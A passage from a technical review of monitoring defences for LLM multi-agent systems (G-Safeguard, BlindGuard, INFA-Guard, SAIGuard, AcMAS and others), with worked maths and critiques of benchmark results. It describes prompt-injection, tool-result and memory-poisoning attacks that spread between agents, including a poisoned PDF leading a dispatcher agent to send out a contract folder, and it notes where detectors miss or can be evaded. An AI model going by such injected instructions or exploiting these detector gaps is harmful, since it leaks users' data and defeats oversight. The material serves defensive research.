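where hᵢ is the agent's own vector, j stands for each agent that sends messages to i, and eⱼᵢ is the edge vector from j to i. The function ψ mixes a sender's vector with the edge vector, AGGR pools the results from all the senders, and COMB merges the pooled result with the agent's own vector. The network repeats this several times. After one update, an agent's vector reflects the agents that write to it directly, and after two it also reflects the agents that write to those.

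The network then computes

pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ)),

where f turns the final vector into one number and σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, as in CP-WBFT's probe. The result, pᵢ, is the estimated probability that agent i is compromised. For the next round, G-Safeguard removes the outgoing links of every flagged agent:

links in round t + 1 = planned links in round t + 1, minus all links out of agents flagged in round t.

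A flagged agent can still receive messages. Wang and colleagues mention other possible responses, such as filtering the agent's messages or warning the user. Unlike in Self-Anchored Consensus, scoring adds no calls to a large language model.

As written, the update uses information only from an agent's senders. The first agent in a chain has none, so the network has to classify it from its own output alone, even though an injected document may well enter the system there.

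### One round on a four-agent chain

Suppose agents A, B, C and D discuss a multiple-choice question, and each reads what the agent before it wrote in the previous round. A is an attacker that argues for a wrong answer. B has read A's argument and now partly agrees.

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this constructed example replaces each vector with a single number, from 0 for ordinary text to 1 for text that closely resembles the attacks in the training data. The update averages an agent's own number with the number it receives from its sender. The probability that the agent is compromised is σ(10 × (h − 0.7)), where h is the updated number, and G-Safeguard flags agents whose probability is above 0.5.

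| Agent | Own text | From its sender | After the update | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | below 0.01 |

G-Safeguard flags A and cuts its link to B:

```
Round 1:   A ---> B ---> C ---> D

Round 2:   A      B ---> C ---> D
```

B's text alone would have given it a 0.02 probability of being compromised. Because B listens to A, the graph raised that to 0.27, an increase that a filter for single messages would miss. But B is still below the threshold, so if A has already persuaded it, B can pass the wrong answer to C in round 2.

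### Training on staged attacks

The network learns from conversations in which the compromised agents are labeled. Wang and colleagues staged these conversations with agents running on GPT-4o-mini and made some of the agents attackers, so they knew the correct labels. They generated graphs with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the possible links, combined them with questions, and sampled 800 of the combinations.

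For each agent, training tries to reduce

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for any other. An attacker that receives a probability of 0.88 adds 0.13 to the total, and one that receives 0.27 adds 1.31 (own arithmetic, with natural logarithms).

The researchers used three types of attack. In the prompt-injection tests, attackers argued for wrong answers to questions from the CommonsenseQA (CSQA), MMLU and GSM8K benchmarks. In the tool attacks, they passed on harmful instructions from InjecAgent, a benchmark of instructions hidden in tool results. In the memory attacks, they spread conclusions drawn from false statements in their own memories.

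The tests covered chains, trees, stars and random graphs, with groups running on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek-V3.

### Stopping the spread

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or incorrectly, so it includes ordinary mistakes. It presumably excludes the attackers, since it starts at 0% in some tests. The table shows the rate in each round for agents connected in a chain. Round 0 appears to be the agents' behaviour before they exchange messages.

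| Test | Defence | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA, GPT-4o-mini | None | 29.06% | 38.12% | 44.06% | 45.93% |
| | G-Safeguard | 26.88% | 27.50% | 29.06% | 27.50% |
| Tool attack, GPT-4o-mini | None | 3.07% | 23.08% | 33.46% | 36.54% |
| | G-Safeguard | 1.92% | 2.69% | 2.69% | 2.69% |
| Memory attack, GPT-4o-mini | None | 8.78% | 14.04% | 16.96% | 18.13% |
| | G-Safeguard | 8.19% | 9.36% | 10.53% | 9.95% |
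| GSM8K, GPT-4o | None | 14.16% | 10.92% | 10.83% | 10.83% |
| | G-Safeguard | 14.16% | 10.00% | 10.83% | 10.00% |

On CSQA, G-Safeguard stopped nearly all of the spread. The rate rose by 16.87 points over three rounds without the defence and by 0.62 points with it (own arithmetic). The remaining 27.50% is close to the starting rate, so most of it probably comes from questions GPT-4o-mini would have got wrong anyway, and cutting links does not correct those errors.

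The tool attack shows the effect more clearly because few agents misbehaved at the start. In the paper's main results, 36.54% of agents were misbehaving by the end without the defence, and 2.96% with it. (The round-by-round results give 2.69%, so one figure probably has two digits swapped.) The researchers had selected instructions that failed against GPT-4o-mini, yet more than a third of the undefended agents followed them after hearing from other agents. This supports the earlier suspicion that a model can resist an instruction in a tool result and still accept it from another agent.

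The defence barely helped GPT-4o on GSM8K, where the final error rate was 10.83% without it and 10.00% with it. That is a difference of about two answers in 240 (own calculation from the percentages). The attack had failed even without the defence. Undefended agents made fewer errors after talking to each other than before, so there was no spread of errors to stop.

The shape of the network mattered much less once G-Safeguard was running. Without the defence, the final rate with DeepSeek-V3 on CSQA ranged from 55% on the chain to 76% on the random graph. G-Safeguard narrowed the range to 29–32% across all four shapes. A company that trusts its detector could therefore worry less about choosing a sparse graph, but only against attacks that the detector recognises.

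### Larger groups

A graph neural network applies the same update to every agent, however many there are, so it can monitor groups larger than those in its training data. Wang and colleagues trained one on groups of eight agents and used it on groups of 20 to 80. They don't name the model that the agents in these larger groups ran on. This table shows the attack success rate after three rounds of prompt injection.

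| Agents | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.93% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.66% | 3.04% |
| 50 | 23.00% | 3.50% |
| 65 | 50.77% | 11.54% |
| 80 | 22.81% | 2.19% |

The group of 65 agents was the hardest to protect, but its rate was already 6.92% at the start of the defended run. The group of 80 did better, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

In another test, agents took on distinct roles using CAMEL, a role-playing framework. G-Safeguard identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy on CSQA and MMLU questions.

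### Other models

Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on GPT-4o-mini's conversations transfers easily to other models. Their results support this much better for wrong answers than for tool attacks. The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds, without and with the defence, averaged over the four shapes (my calculation from the round-by-round results).

| Model | CSQA | Tool attack | Memory attack |
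|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.6 → 29.5% | 37.6 → 3.4% | 16.3 → 10.5% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 → 23.6% | 9.7 → 3.0% | 18.9 → 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.4 → 36.3% | 69.0 → 55.4% | 44.9 → 16.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.7 → 28.9% | 20.2 → 26.9% | 44.0 → 32.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.3 → 30.3% | 52.0 → 38.4% | 35.7 → 14.3% |

On CSQA, G-Safeguard improved results for every model by roughly 15 points or more. Against tool attacks, it prevented most of the successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, but a much smaller share of those on Llama and DeepSeek-V3. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack success rate was higher with the defence in all four network shapes, rising from 20.83% to 29.16% in the chain.

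That chain result is about ten more bad responses out of 120 (my calculation from the decimals). Chance may explain part of it, but probably doesn't explain a rise on every shape. The detector may have missed the attackers and cut off honest agents that would have contradicted them. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the increase. The average reduction they report for tool attacks, 12.67 points, combines these results with the large gains for GPT-4o-mini.

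Some of the figures also look unreliable. On the MMLU chain, the undefended rates for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are identical in rounds 1 and 2 (33.57% and 40.07%) and differ by only 0.01 points in round 3, so one row probably contains numbers copied from the other. The paper's largest reported improvement for MMLU chains, 33.23 points, depends on the DeepSeek-V3 row. For tool attacks on the DeepSeek-V3 chain, the main results show the rate unchanged at 42.67%, but the round-by-round results show it rising to 50.88%. The averages above use 50.88%.

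### Tests by other researchers

Miao and colleagues reproduced G-Safeguard's basic result in 2025, using GPT-4o-mini and three compromised agents per group. Across their tests, the probability that it scored a random compromised agent higher than a random honest one was 94% to 100%. On the CSQA chain, it reduced attack success after three rounds from 42.33% to 19.33%.

G-Safeguard performs much worse on types of attack it wasn't trained on. When Miao and colleagues trained it on prompt injection and tested it on memory attacks, its score on memory attacks fell from 94–96% to 60–64%, where 50% is guessing. A detector trained on labelled attacks learns what those attacks look like, so a company would have to stage or collect new examples to cover other types.

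The re-run also made detection easier, because exactly three agents were compromised and the researchers had the detector flag the three with the highest scores. A company wouldn't know how many of its agents were compromised, if any. It would have to choose a score threshold, and one that catches every attacker may also flag honest agents.

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested G-Safeguard on ordinary errors instead of attacks. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4 solved puzzles in simulated escape rooms. With full training labels, G-Safeguard had an 83% chance of ranking a random faulty action above a random correct one. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 88% without using the graph. It used the text of the actions so far, their length and the time they took.

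With only 5% of the faulty actions labelled, G-Safeguard's ranking score was still 80%. But its F1 score, which falls when a detector misses faults or raises false alarms, dropped from 0.55 to 0.32.

Ma and colleagues also looked at puzzles in which several actions failed. The fully trained G-Safeguard caught 17% of the first errors, 64% of the middle ones and 68% of the last ones. XGBoost caught 38% of the first errors. A detector that learns from an agent's senders has little information before an error has spread, which may partly explain the gap. Stopping a cascade depends on catching the first error. However, the experiment contained no attackers, and an attacker's first message may be easier to detect than an honest miscalculation.

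### Too late for the first victims

G-Safeguard acts only after a round is over. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time it identifies an attacker, and that it mainly limits further spread. *SAIGuard* (2026) describes a later system that tries to act before messages arrive.

In the paper's formal description, an agent starts work once every agent that sends it messages has finished. On a chain, a planted instruction could therefore travel from the first agent to the last within one round, before G-Safeguard has checked anything. This does little damage in a group debating a quiz question, because the agents can reconsider in later rounds. But in the supplier team, the dispatcher could send the contract folder during that round, and cutting its links afterwards wouldn't recover the folder.

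### Losing the agent's work

Cutting an agent's outgoing links removes its useful messages along with its harmful ones. On a chain, it also separates all later agents from all earlier ones. If G-Safeguard flags B in the example, C and D no longer receive messages from A or B, even if A is honest.

The question-answering tests barely measure this loss. Every agent in them works on the same question, so the group can ignore one and still have several complete answers. The supplier team, however, divides its work, and only the reader opens the suppliers' PDFs. If G-Safeguard cuts off the reader after one poisoned file, the team also gets no summaries of the harmless files the reader had yet to process. To finish the weekly report, the company would need a second reader or a way to repair the first.

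## BlindGuard and INFA-Guard: unknown attacks and infected agents

G-Safeguard did badly on a type of attack it hadn't been trained on, and cutting off an agent also deprived the group of that agent's work. BlindGuard, from August 2025, addresses unfamiliar attacks by training only on ordinary conversations. To reduce the lost work, INFA-Guard, from January 2026, replaces attackers, repairs the agents they have persuaded, and leaves the links between agents in place.

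### Artificial anomalies

BlindGuard's training data contains no attacks. As in G-Safeguard, an embedding model turns each agent's reply into a vector, x. The training procedure then picks some agents at random and adds noise to their vectors:

x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the original vector, ε/‖ε‖ is a random direction of length 1, and α sets the amount of noise. Miao and colleagues use α = 0.8, so each artificial anomaly lies 80% of the original vector's length away from it. Nobody has to write a hostile message, because the noise goes straight into the numbers.

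How well BlindGuard detects attackers depends on the amount of noise, α. In a prompt-injection test, its ranking score (the chance that it scored a random attacker above a random honest agent) was 75.1% with α = 0.8, 62.7% with α = 10, and 52.4%, barely better than guessing, with α = 0.03.

BlindGuard describes each agent at three levels: its own reply, the average of its neighbours' replies, and the average of all the replies in the group. A small neural network condenses these into one vector, z. The group average is meant to catch attackers that back one another up, because all the agents on one branch of a tree might agree with their neighbours and still differ from the rest of the group.

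Training pulls the vectors of normal agents together and pushes the artificial anomalies away from them. During a real run there is no added noise, and each agent receives the score

sᵢ = −(1/N) × [cos(zᵢ, z₁) + … + cos(zᵢ, z_N)],

where N is the number of agents and cos is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and lower for vectors that diverge. The agent least like the others scores highest. BlindGuard then cuts the outgoing links of the top scorers.

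Much of the detection seems to come from this final comparison. When Miao and colleagues applied the same score to untrained embeddings, it ranked agents correctly 71–75% of the time in memory attacks, compared with 73–76% for the full system. Training helped more against prompt injection on the chain, tree and star, where it raised the figure from 66–68% to 75–86%, but it lowered the figure slightly on the random graph.

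### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

The table shows attack success after three rounds in groups running on GPT-4o-mini, averaged over four graph shapes (own arithmetic).

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | BlindGuard's ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 41.9% | 19.1% | 24.9% | 79% |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 37.6% | 18.5% | 21.8% | 85% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 11.9% | 5.5% | 7.5% | 69% |
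| Tool attack | 44.1% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 86% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 22.8% | 3.9% | 8.4% | 83% |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 24.8% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 75% |
| Memory attack, CSQA, with G-Safeguard trained on prompt injection | – | 14.9% | 9.4% | 76% |

G-Safeguard did better wherever it had trained on labelled attacks. In the last row, where it hadn't trained on memory attacks, BlindGuard did better except on the random graph, where both were at 13.33%. This is the comparison's only pairing of a familiar and an unfamiliar attack type, so it doesn't show how often BlindGuard would do better.

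BlindGuard's margin over simpler methods is also uneven. On tool attacks, two general-purpose anomaly detectors, DOMINANT and PREM, did about as well. PREM ranked agents correctly 86% of the time on the random graph, compared with 80% for BlindGuard.

BlindGuard fell further behind G-Safeguard when the agents ran on a weaker model, Qwen3-8B. In randomly connected groups of these agents, prompt injection succeeded against 75.3% of agents without a defence, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard.

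### A harmless hub

Miao and colleagues describe a false alarm in a star network whose agents were answering a multiple-choice question about where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which was honest, and cut its outgoing links. It missed the attacker, an outer agent that sent the central agent a wrong answer. The false alarm happened to contain the attack, because the central agent could no longer pass the answer on and the outer agents had no links to one another.

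It also ended the collaboration, since the outer agents could no longer receive any messages. In the supplier team, where the hub would be the orchestrator, that would stop the weekly report.

In the main tests, BlindGuard flagged exactly as many agents as were compromised, so each false alarm also meant a missed attacker. When Miao and colleagues used a fixed score threshold instead, the success rate of memory attacks rose from 9.33% to 15.67% on the star and from 8.67% to 15.00% on the random graph, but hardly changed on the chain and tree.

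The hub may have stood out because of its position. Its neighbour average combines the replies of all the outer agents, whereas each outer agent's neighbour average is just the hub's reply.

A test on a recommendation system supports the same conclusion. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used agents running on Qwen3-235B, with 100 representing users and 50 to 200 representing films. The researchers compromised a quarter of each kind. BlindGuard moderately reduced the spread among user agents in most settings but did little for film agents, except with the smallest catalogue. Hu and colleagues suggest that the detector became unreliable because films vary in how many users they deal with, while every user deals with the same number of films. They weren't promoting a rival detector, but they rebuilt BlindGuard's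 encoder to suit their network, so this isn't an exact test of the original.

### What counts as normal

BlindGuard treats difference from the group as a sign of attack, but honest agents also differ for ordinary reasons. One question in Miao and colleagues' tests asked for the chance that a boy would have to hand in his homework. Honest agents could look like outliers if they added their own assumption or formatted the calculation unusually, and malicious agents could pass as normal if they stayed on topic.

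These agents were at least all answering the same question, whereas in the supplier team the analyst writes about prices and the dispatcher writes about recipients and attachments. The dispatcher would look unusual every week, and more so when it had nothing to send.

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It notes that normal behaviour depends on the context, and that a fixed idea of it may work badly. Its detector, XG-Guard, summarises the theme of each conversation and measures how far each agent strays from it. This lets the standard change between tasks, but it doesn't obviously help when one task requires agents to do different things. The company could instead compare the dispatcher with its own past behaviour, but then the first honest email to a new supplier would look suspicious.

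BlindGuard can also flag the wrong agents once an attack has spread. Suppose eight agents answer a question, and three attackers argue for the same wrong answer. For simplicity, let cos be 1 for two agents that agree and 0 for two that don't. Each attacker scores −3/8 and each honest agent −5/8, so BlindGuard flags the attackers. If two honest agents adopt the wrong answer before the check, the scores swap, and BlindGuard cuts off the three agents that are still right (own example). This is less likely because BlindGuard normally runs after the first replies, before the agents influence one another. But any attackers it misses then can keep persuading others.

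### Attackers and the agents they persuade

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats infected agents as a separate class. It defines them as agents that the attacker doesn't control directly and that answered correctly before the discussion but wrongly in a later round. Silencing the attacker doesn't correct these agents, and they may go on spreading the error.

INFA-Guard tested this by neutralising the attackers after one round and leaving the infected agents alone. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks than when both groups were dealt with.

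The definition makes labelling easy when questions have a known answer, but it also counts an honest agent as infected if its own reasoning leads it to a mistake. For a supplier report with no answer key, someone would have to judge every reply. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that INFA-Guard relies on staged attacks and correct labels. It is therefore a supervised detector and does not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks, which BlindGuard addresses.

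INFA-Guard distinguishes attackers from infected agents by looking for change, since an attacker is hostile from the start and an infected agent changes its position. Its graph neural network receives each agent's latest reply, the difference between that reply and the previous one, and the average of all the agent's replies so far. It outputs the probability that the agent is an attacker and the probability that it is infected. In the first round there is no earlier reply to compare, so the detector has no evidence of change.

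It also uses the graph. Zhou and colleagues reason that an agent can catch an infection only from a neighbour, so an infected agent surrounded by honest ones is implausible. Training penalises such predictions by

P × (1 − A)² × (1 − B)²,

where P is the probability that the agent is infected, A is the highest probability that any neighbour is an attacker, and B is the highest probability that any neighbour is infected. If P is 0.8, A is 0.1 and B is 0.2, the penalty is 0.41. If one neighbour looks like an attacker and A rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.005 (own arithmetic).

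Similar rules correct the predictions during a run. INFA-Guard clears an isolated suspect if it is more than two steps from any flagged attacker and its infection probability isn't rising. Otherwise it also flags the suspect's most suspicious neighbour. This can expose an attacker that the network missed, but it flags an innocent neighbour if the suspect merely made a mistake of its own.

INFA-Guard replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent least likely to be an attacker. It keeps infected agents in the discussion but has GPT-4o rewrite their replies to remove harmful or misleading content.

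### The reported results

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with several earlier defences. AgentSafe checks agents' identities and uses tiered access rules to limit the flow of sensitive data. AgentXposed questions agents using a personality framework from psychology, then either steers suspects back to the task ("Guide") or removes them ("Kick"). Inspector is an independent reviewer that corrects messages. The table shows attack success, measured per agent, after three rounds with GPT-4o-mini on random graphs.

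| Defence | CSQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 41.0% | 18.0% | 67.5% | 38.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 17.5% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| AgentSafe | 55.6% | 35.4% | 31.3% | 12.0% | 24.3% |
| AgentXposed, Guide | 55.3% | 42.0% | 26.7% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| AgentXposed, Kick | 49.0% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 25.3% |
| Inspector | 26.9% | 19.2% | 12.4% | 24.3% | 25.5% |
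| INFA-Guard | 23.3% | 15.0% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

AgentSafe did well against tool attacks but hardly helped on CSQA, perhaps because access rules do little to stop a wrong answer from an agent that is allowed to answer. On GSM8K, the group made more errors with either AgentSafe or AgentXposed than with no defence.

INFA-Guard had the lowest rate in every column, tying with G-Safeguard on GSM8K. With INFA-Guard, the majority of agents were right on 76.7% of CSQA questions, compared with 68.3% with G-Safeguard. These percentages fit a set of 60 questions, which would make the difference five questions (own arithmetic).

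With Qwen3-235B as the agents' model, INFA-Guard cut attack success on CSQA from 79.3% to 13.4%. Zhou and colleagues claim that INFA-Guard had the lowest attack success rate in all scenarios with both models, but in their table AgentSafe reduced the success rate of tool attacks on the Qwen3 groups to 0.3%, compared with 3.7% for INFA-Guard.

### Does repair save the agent's work?

With GPT-4o-mini, INFA-Guard's rate in tool attacks fell from 6.2% after the first round to 2.1% after the third, while G-Safeguard's rose from 9.3% to 13.1%. We would expect this pattern if INFA-Guard's repairs were helping infected agents recover. On CSQA and in memory attacks, however, INFA-Guard already had nearly all of its lead over G-Safeguard after the first round.

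Part of that early lead may come from GPT-4o. Its instructions for rewriting a reply include giving the correct answer, so a stronger model was in effect answering for the weaker ones. Inspector, which also used GPT-4o, beat G-Safeguard on CSQA too. But GPT-4o's knowledge can't fully explain the lead, because Inspector barely helped the Qwen3 groups, where attack success on CSQA was still 76.3%.

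A rewrite can preserve useful work if the reviewer can tell which parts of a reply are sound. In the supplier team, GPT-4o might delete the request to send the contract folder and keep the summary of the PDF. But GPT-4o is given only the question and the agents' messages, and may not have the PDF itself. If it mistook an unusual but accurate price for an error and changed it, the team would lose the correct price without anyone noticing.

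Replacement is harder on a team with separate roles. INFA-Guard copies the trusted agent's model, role, memory and tools, which makes sense when all the agents are answering the same question. If it replaced the compromised reader with a copy of the checker, the team would have two checkers and no reader to open the PDFs.

Correcting a reply also does not change what agents have stored, so the archivist's note would remain in memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), which presents a defence for agent memory, classes INFA-Guard as controlling only the communication graph, with no check on what agents write to memory or retrieve from it.

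Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PropGuard*, describe a more thorough repair. Their system looks for the earliest contaminated step, fixes the message, memory entry or tool result behind it, and has the affected agents redo their later work. They also tried cutting links instead, with the rest of the system unchanged. On random graphs with GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks in which the group withstood the attack was then lower:

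| Response | CSQA | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut links | 76.7% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Repair the source and redo later work | 83.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

This is better evidence for repair than a comparison of two different detectors, because most of the system stayed the same. It still measures only whether the group resisted the attack, not how much of an agent's other work survived.

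### Who ran the tests

The authors of each new method also ran the comparison that favoured it. Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard against G-Safeguard on unfamiliar attacks, Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard, and Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard. All three teams ran tool attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark on random graphs of GPT-4o-mini agents, and reported these success rates after three rounds:

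| Defence | Miao and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 67.5% | 48.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 5.1% | 13.1% | 25.3% |
| BlindGuard | 17.7% | – | – |
| AgentSafe | – | 12.0% | 25.0% |
| AgentXposed, Kick | – | 50.3% | 46.7% |
| INFA-Guard | – | 2.1% | 17.7% |
| PropGuard | – | – | 7.3% |

G-Safeguard's rate varies fivefold between research teams, and INFA-Guard's is eight times as high in Yan and colleagues' test as in the INFA-Guard paper. Differences in the sampled graphs, questions and training could explain some of this variation without any bias. Developers may also tune their own method more carefully than they set up a competitor's.

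INFA-Guard still did better than G-Safeguard overall in the later test, but by a smaller margin. Across five kinds of attack and four graph shapes, INFA-Guard had the lower attack success rate in 12 of 20 comparisons, G-Safeguard had the lower rate in six, and they tied in two (own count). On CSQA with a random graph, G-Safeguard's rate was slightly lower, at 27.3% compared with 28.7% for INFA-Guard. INFA-Guard's advantage was clearest against memory attacks, where it had the lower rate on all four graph shapes. Yan and colleagues had no obvious reason to favour either of these two defences, so their results deserve more weight than the larger margins reported by INFA-Guard's own developers.

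## SAIGuard and AcMAS: checking messages before delivery and reading model activations

G-Safeguard may flag an agent only after others have read its messages. SAIGuard (June 2026) estimates how each message would affect the group before the recipient sees it. AcMAS (July 2026) reads the activations of each agent's language model, so it can flag an agent even when its text looks normal.

### How SAIGuard tests a message

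Suppose the supplier team's reader is about to send its summary of the poisoned PDF to the archivist. An embedding model turns each agent's role, memory, tools and past messages into a vector, h, and the summary into another vector, m. SAIGuard appends m to the archivist's vector, giving (h, m), and zeros to every other agent's, giving (h, 0).

As in G-Safeguard, a graph neural network then updates the vectors, with each layer standing for one round of messages. The experiments used two layers, so the summary can affect the agents the archivist writes to and the agents they write to in turn. The network also pools the vectors into one for the whole group. The simulation doesn't run a language model for the next rounds, so it produces vectors and doesn't show what the dispatcher would do.

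A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild these vectors. It trains only on harmless runs, so it should rebuild familiar patterns accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. Each agent's score is the squared error

eᵢ = ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

where xᵢ is the simulated vector and x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt one. The group vector gets a score in the same way. SAIGuard flags the message if the group's score or any agent's score exceeds its threshold,

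threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD.

The median comes from the scores of harmless runs, and the MAD is the median distance of those scores from it. Suppose five harmless scores are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 30 (own example). The median is 10, the MAD is 1, and the threshold is 14.4. A threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would be 38.4, raised by the single score of 30, and would miss an attack scoring 20. With the stricter threshold, SAIGuard would catch that attack but also flag the harmless message that scored 30.

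### How much the simulation contributes

SAIGuard's decoder learns to rebuild the simulated vectors whether or not they are good forecasts, because training never compares them with what the agents went on to do.

In *SAIGuard*'s test on memory attacks, removing the simulation reduced the share of hazardous messages that the detector caught from 99.0% to 96.7%. The simulation therefore cut misses from about 33 to 10 per thousand hazardous messages, but most of the detection didn't depend on it.

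The argument for simulating the whole group is based on a pilot with six agents and one tool attack. No agent's vector changed by more than 3%, but the group's vector changed by 51.78%. The paper doesn't explain how the six vectors were combined. If they were added or averaged, they would have to cancel one another almost completely for the group's vector to change this much (own calculation), which seems unlikely for agents working on the same task.

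SAIGuard's published procedure for checking several messages at once also makes little use of the group score. After an alarm, SAIGuard intervenes only against messages with a high agent-level score, so if only the group score is high, it delivers them all. It would therefore let through attacks that are visible only at group level, which are the main reason for simulating the group.

### What happens to a suspect message

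SAIGuard blocks a suspect message that comes from outside the group. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and has the sender rewrite it. Both agents keep their links, so the group keeps their other work.

Asking the sender for a new message works if the sender is honest. But an agent that has already accepted the instruction in the PDF may well write the same summary again.

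In the experiments, SAIGuard turned would-be attackers into ordinary agents by replacing their malicious prompts with harmless ones that the researchers had available. A company that receives a poisoned PDF from a supplier has no clean copy to substitute, so it could still lose the supplier's figures if it blocks the file.

### SAIGuard's results

The main tests used eight GPT-4o-mini agents, three of them under attack, arranged in four graph shapes. SAIGuard's training included none of these attacks. The table shows average attack success.

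| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 19.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 54.1% | 18.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Tampering with messages, MMLU | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

Memory attacks account for four-fifths of SAIGuard's average lead over XG-Guard (own arithmetic), and that part of the lead may be misleading. Three attackers among eight agents are 37.5% of the group, just below the memory-attack rates for G-Safeguard and XG-Guard. Those defences silence attackers without correcting them, so their rates may come mostly from the attackers' own wrong answers. The paper excludes attackers from its measure for tool attacks but doesn't say that it does so for memory attacks.

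Earlier results support this explanation. If all three attackers answered wrongly, the rate among the five honest agents would be 21.9% without a defence and 3.4% with G-Safeguard (own arithmetic), close to the 22.8% and 3.9% that Miao and colleagues measured earlier on the same benchmark with the same model. If this explanation is right, G-Safeguard protected the honest agents about as well as SAIGuard did, although SAIGuard also restored the attacked ones.

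The same problem affects the accuracy results, where SAIGuard averaged 89.8% and XG-Guard 80.1%. The group counts as correct when at least four of its eight agents are right. If three attackers stay wrong, four of the five honest agents must be right, whereas with SAIGuard the four correct answers can come from any of the eight.

On the tool attacks, which are a fairer test, SAIGuard's rate was just over half of XG-Guard's. But all six rival defences acted after the agents had replied, so these tests can't show how much of the benefit came from the simulation and how much from acting earlier.

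*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler check before delivery. It compares each sentence passing between parts of a system with a list of 20 attack phrases and blocks text that is too similar in meaning. With this check, none of the 30 tool attacks succeeded on any of the five models tested, but on four of those models, none had succeeded without it either. Three of the four resisted on their own, while GPT-5 relied heavily on its cloud provider's filter against tool and memory attacks. Attackers could still get past ChannelGuard by rewording their instructions. Comparing SAIGuard with a check like this would show whether its graph and decoder are worth the added complexity.

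The SAIGuard paper doesn't report how much delay the system adds. Its network is small, but every message has to wait for it, and rewriting a message requires another call to a language model. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a different message checker that also slows the system when it runs live, and leaves the balance between speed and safety as an open problem.

### How AcMAS reads an agent

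Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) designed AcMAS, described in *When Agents Go Rogue*, to detect attacks that imitate the format and style of ordinary text. Like CP-WBFT's probe, AcMAS reads a model's hidden states (activations). It uses the vector from the model's last layer at the final token (piece of a word) of an agent's response. Earlier layers worked less well. In one test, the F1 score (explained below) was 0.95 with the last layer, 0.86 with middle layers and 0.71 with the earliest.

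AcMAS doesn't train a classifier in the usual sense. It collects activations from harmless runs, scales each to length 1 and averages them into a prototype, μ. An agent's distance from normal is

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ),

where h is its current activation. AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12.

Xu and colleagues chose that threshold using labelled examples of honest and compromised agents. AcMAS therefore learns normal behaviour without examples of attacks, but needs some to set how much deviation to allow. SAIGuard sets its threshold from harmless runs alone.

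When agents work in rounds, AcMAS updates the prototype after each round, combining 70% of the old version with 30% of the average for agents it hasn't flagged. Without rounds, the prototype stays fixed. AcMAS needs no communication graph because it compares each agent with the prototype rather than with its neighbours.

### What an F1 score measures

Suppose 30 of 100 agents are compromised. A detector flags 36 agents, of which 27 are compromised and 9 are honest, and misses the other 3. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 27/36, or 75%. Its recall, the share of compromised agents it catches, is 27/30, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two:

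F1 = 2 × 27 / (2 × 27 + 9 + 3) = 0.82.

A perfect detector scores 1. A detector that flags all 100 agents scores 0.46, even though its output is useless to the operator, so a score of about 0.4 in a group like this is very poor.

### With and without synchronised rounds

Agents in a synchronised group act in shared rounds, but many real systems are unsynchronised. Each agent starts when its task is ready, so one may run three times while another waits. A graph-based detector then receives a mixture of new and old messages that may look nothing like the complete rounds in its training data.

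Xu and colleagues tested both arrangements with agents running on gpt-oss-20b. They used stealthy prompt injection on CSQA and GSM8K, tool attacks from InjecAgent, and memory attacks on PoisonRAG and HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. The table shows averages across these five tests, calculated for this report.

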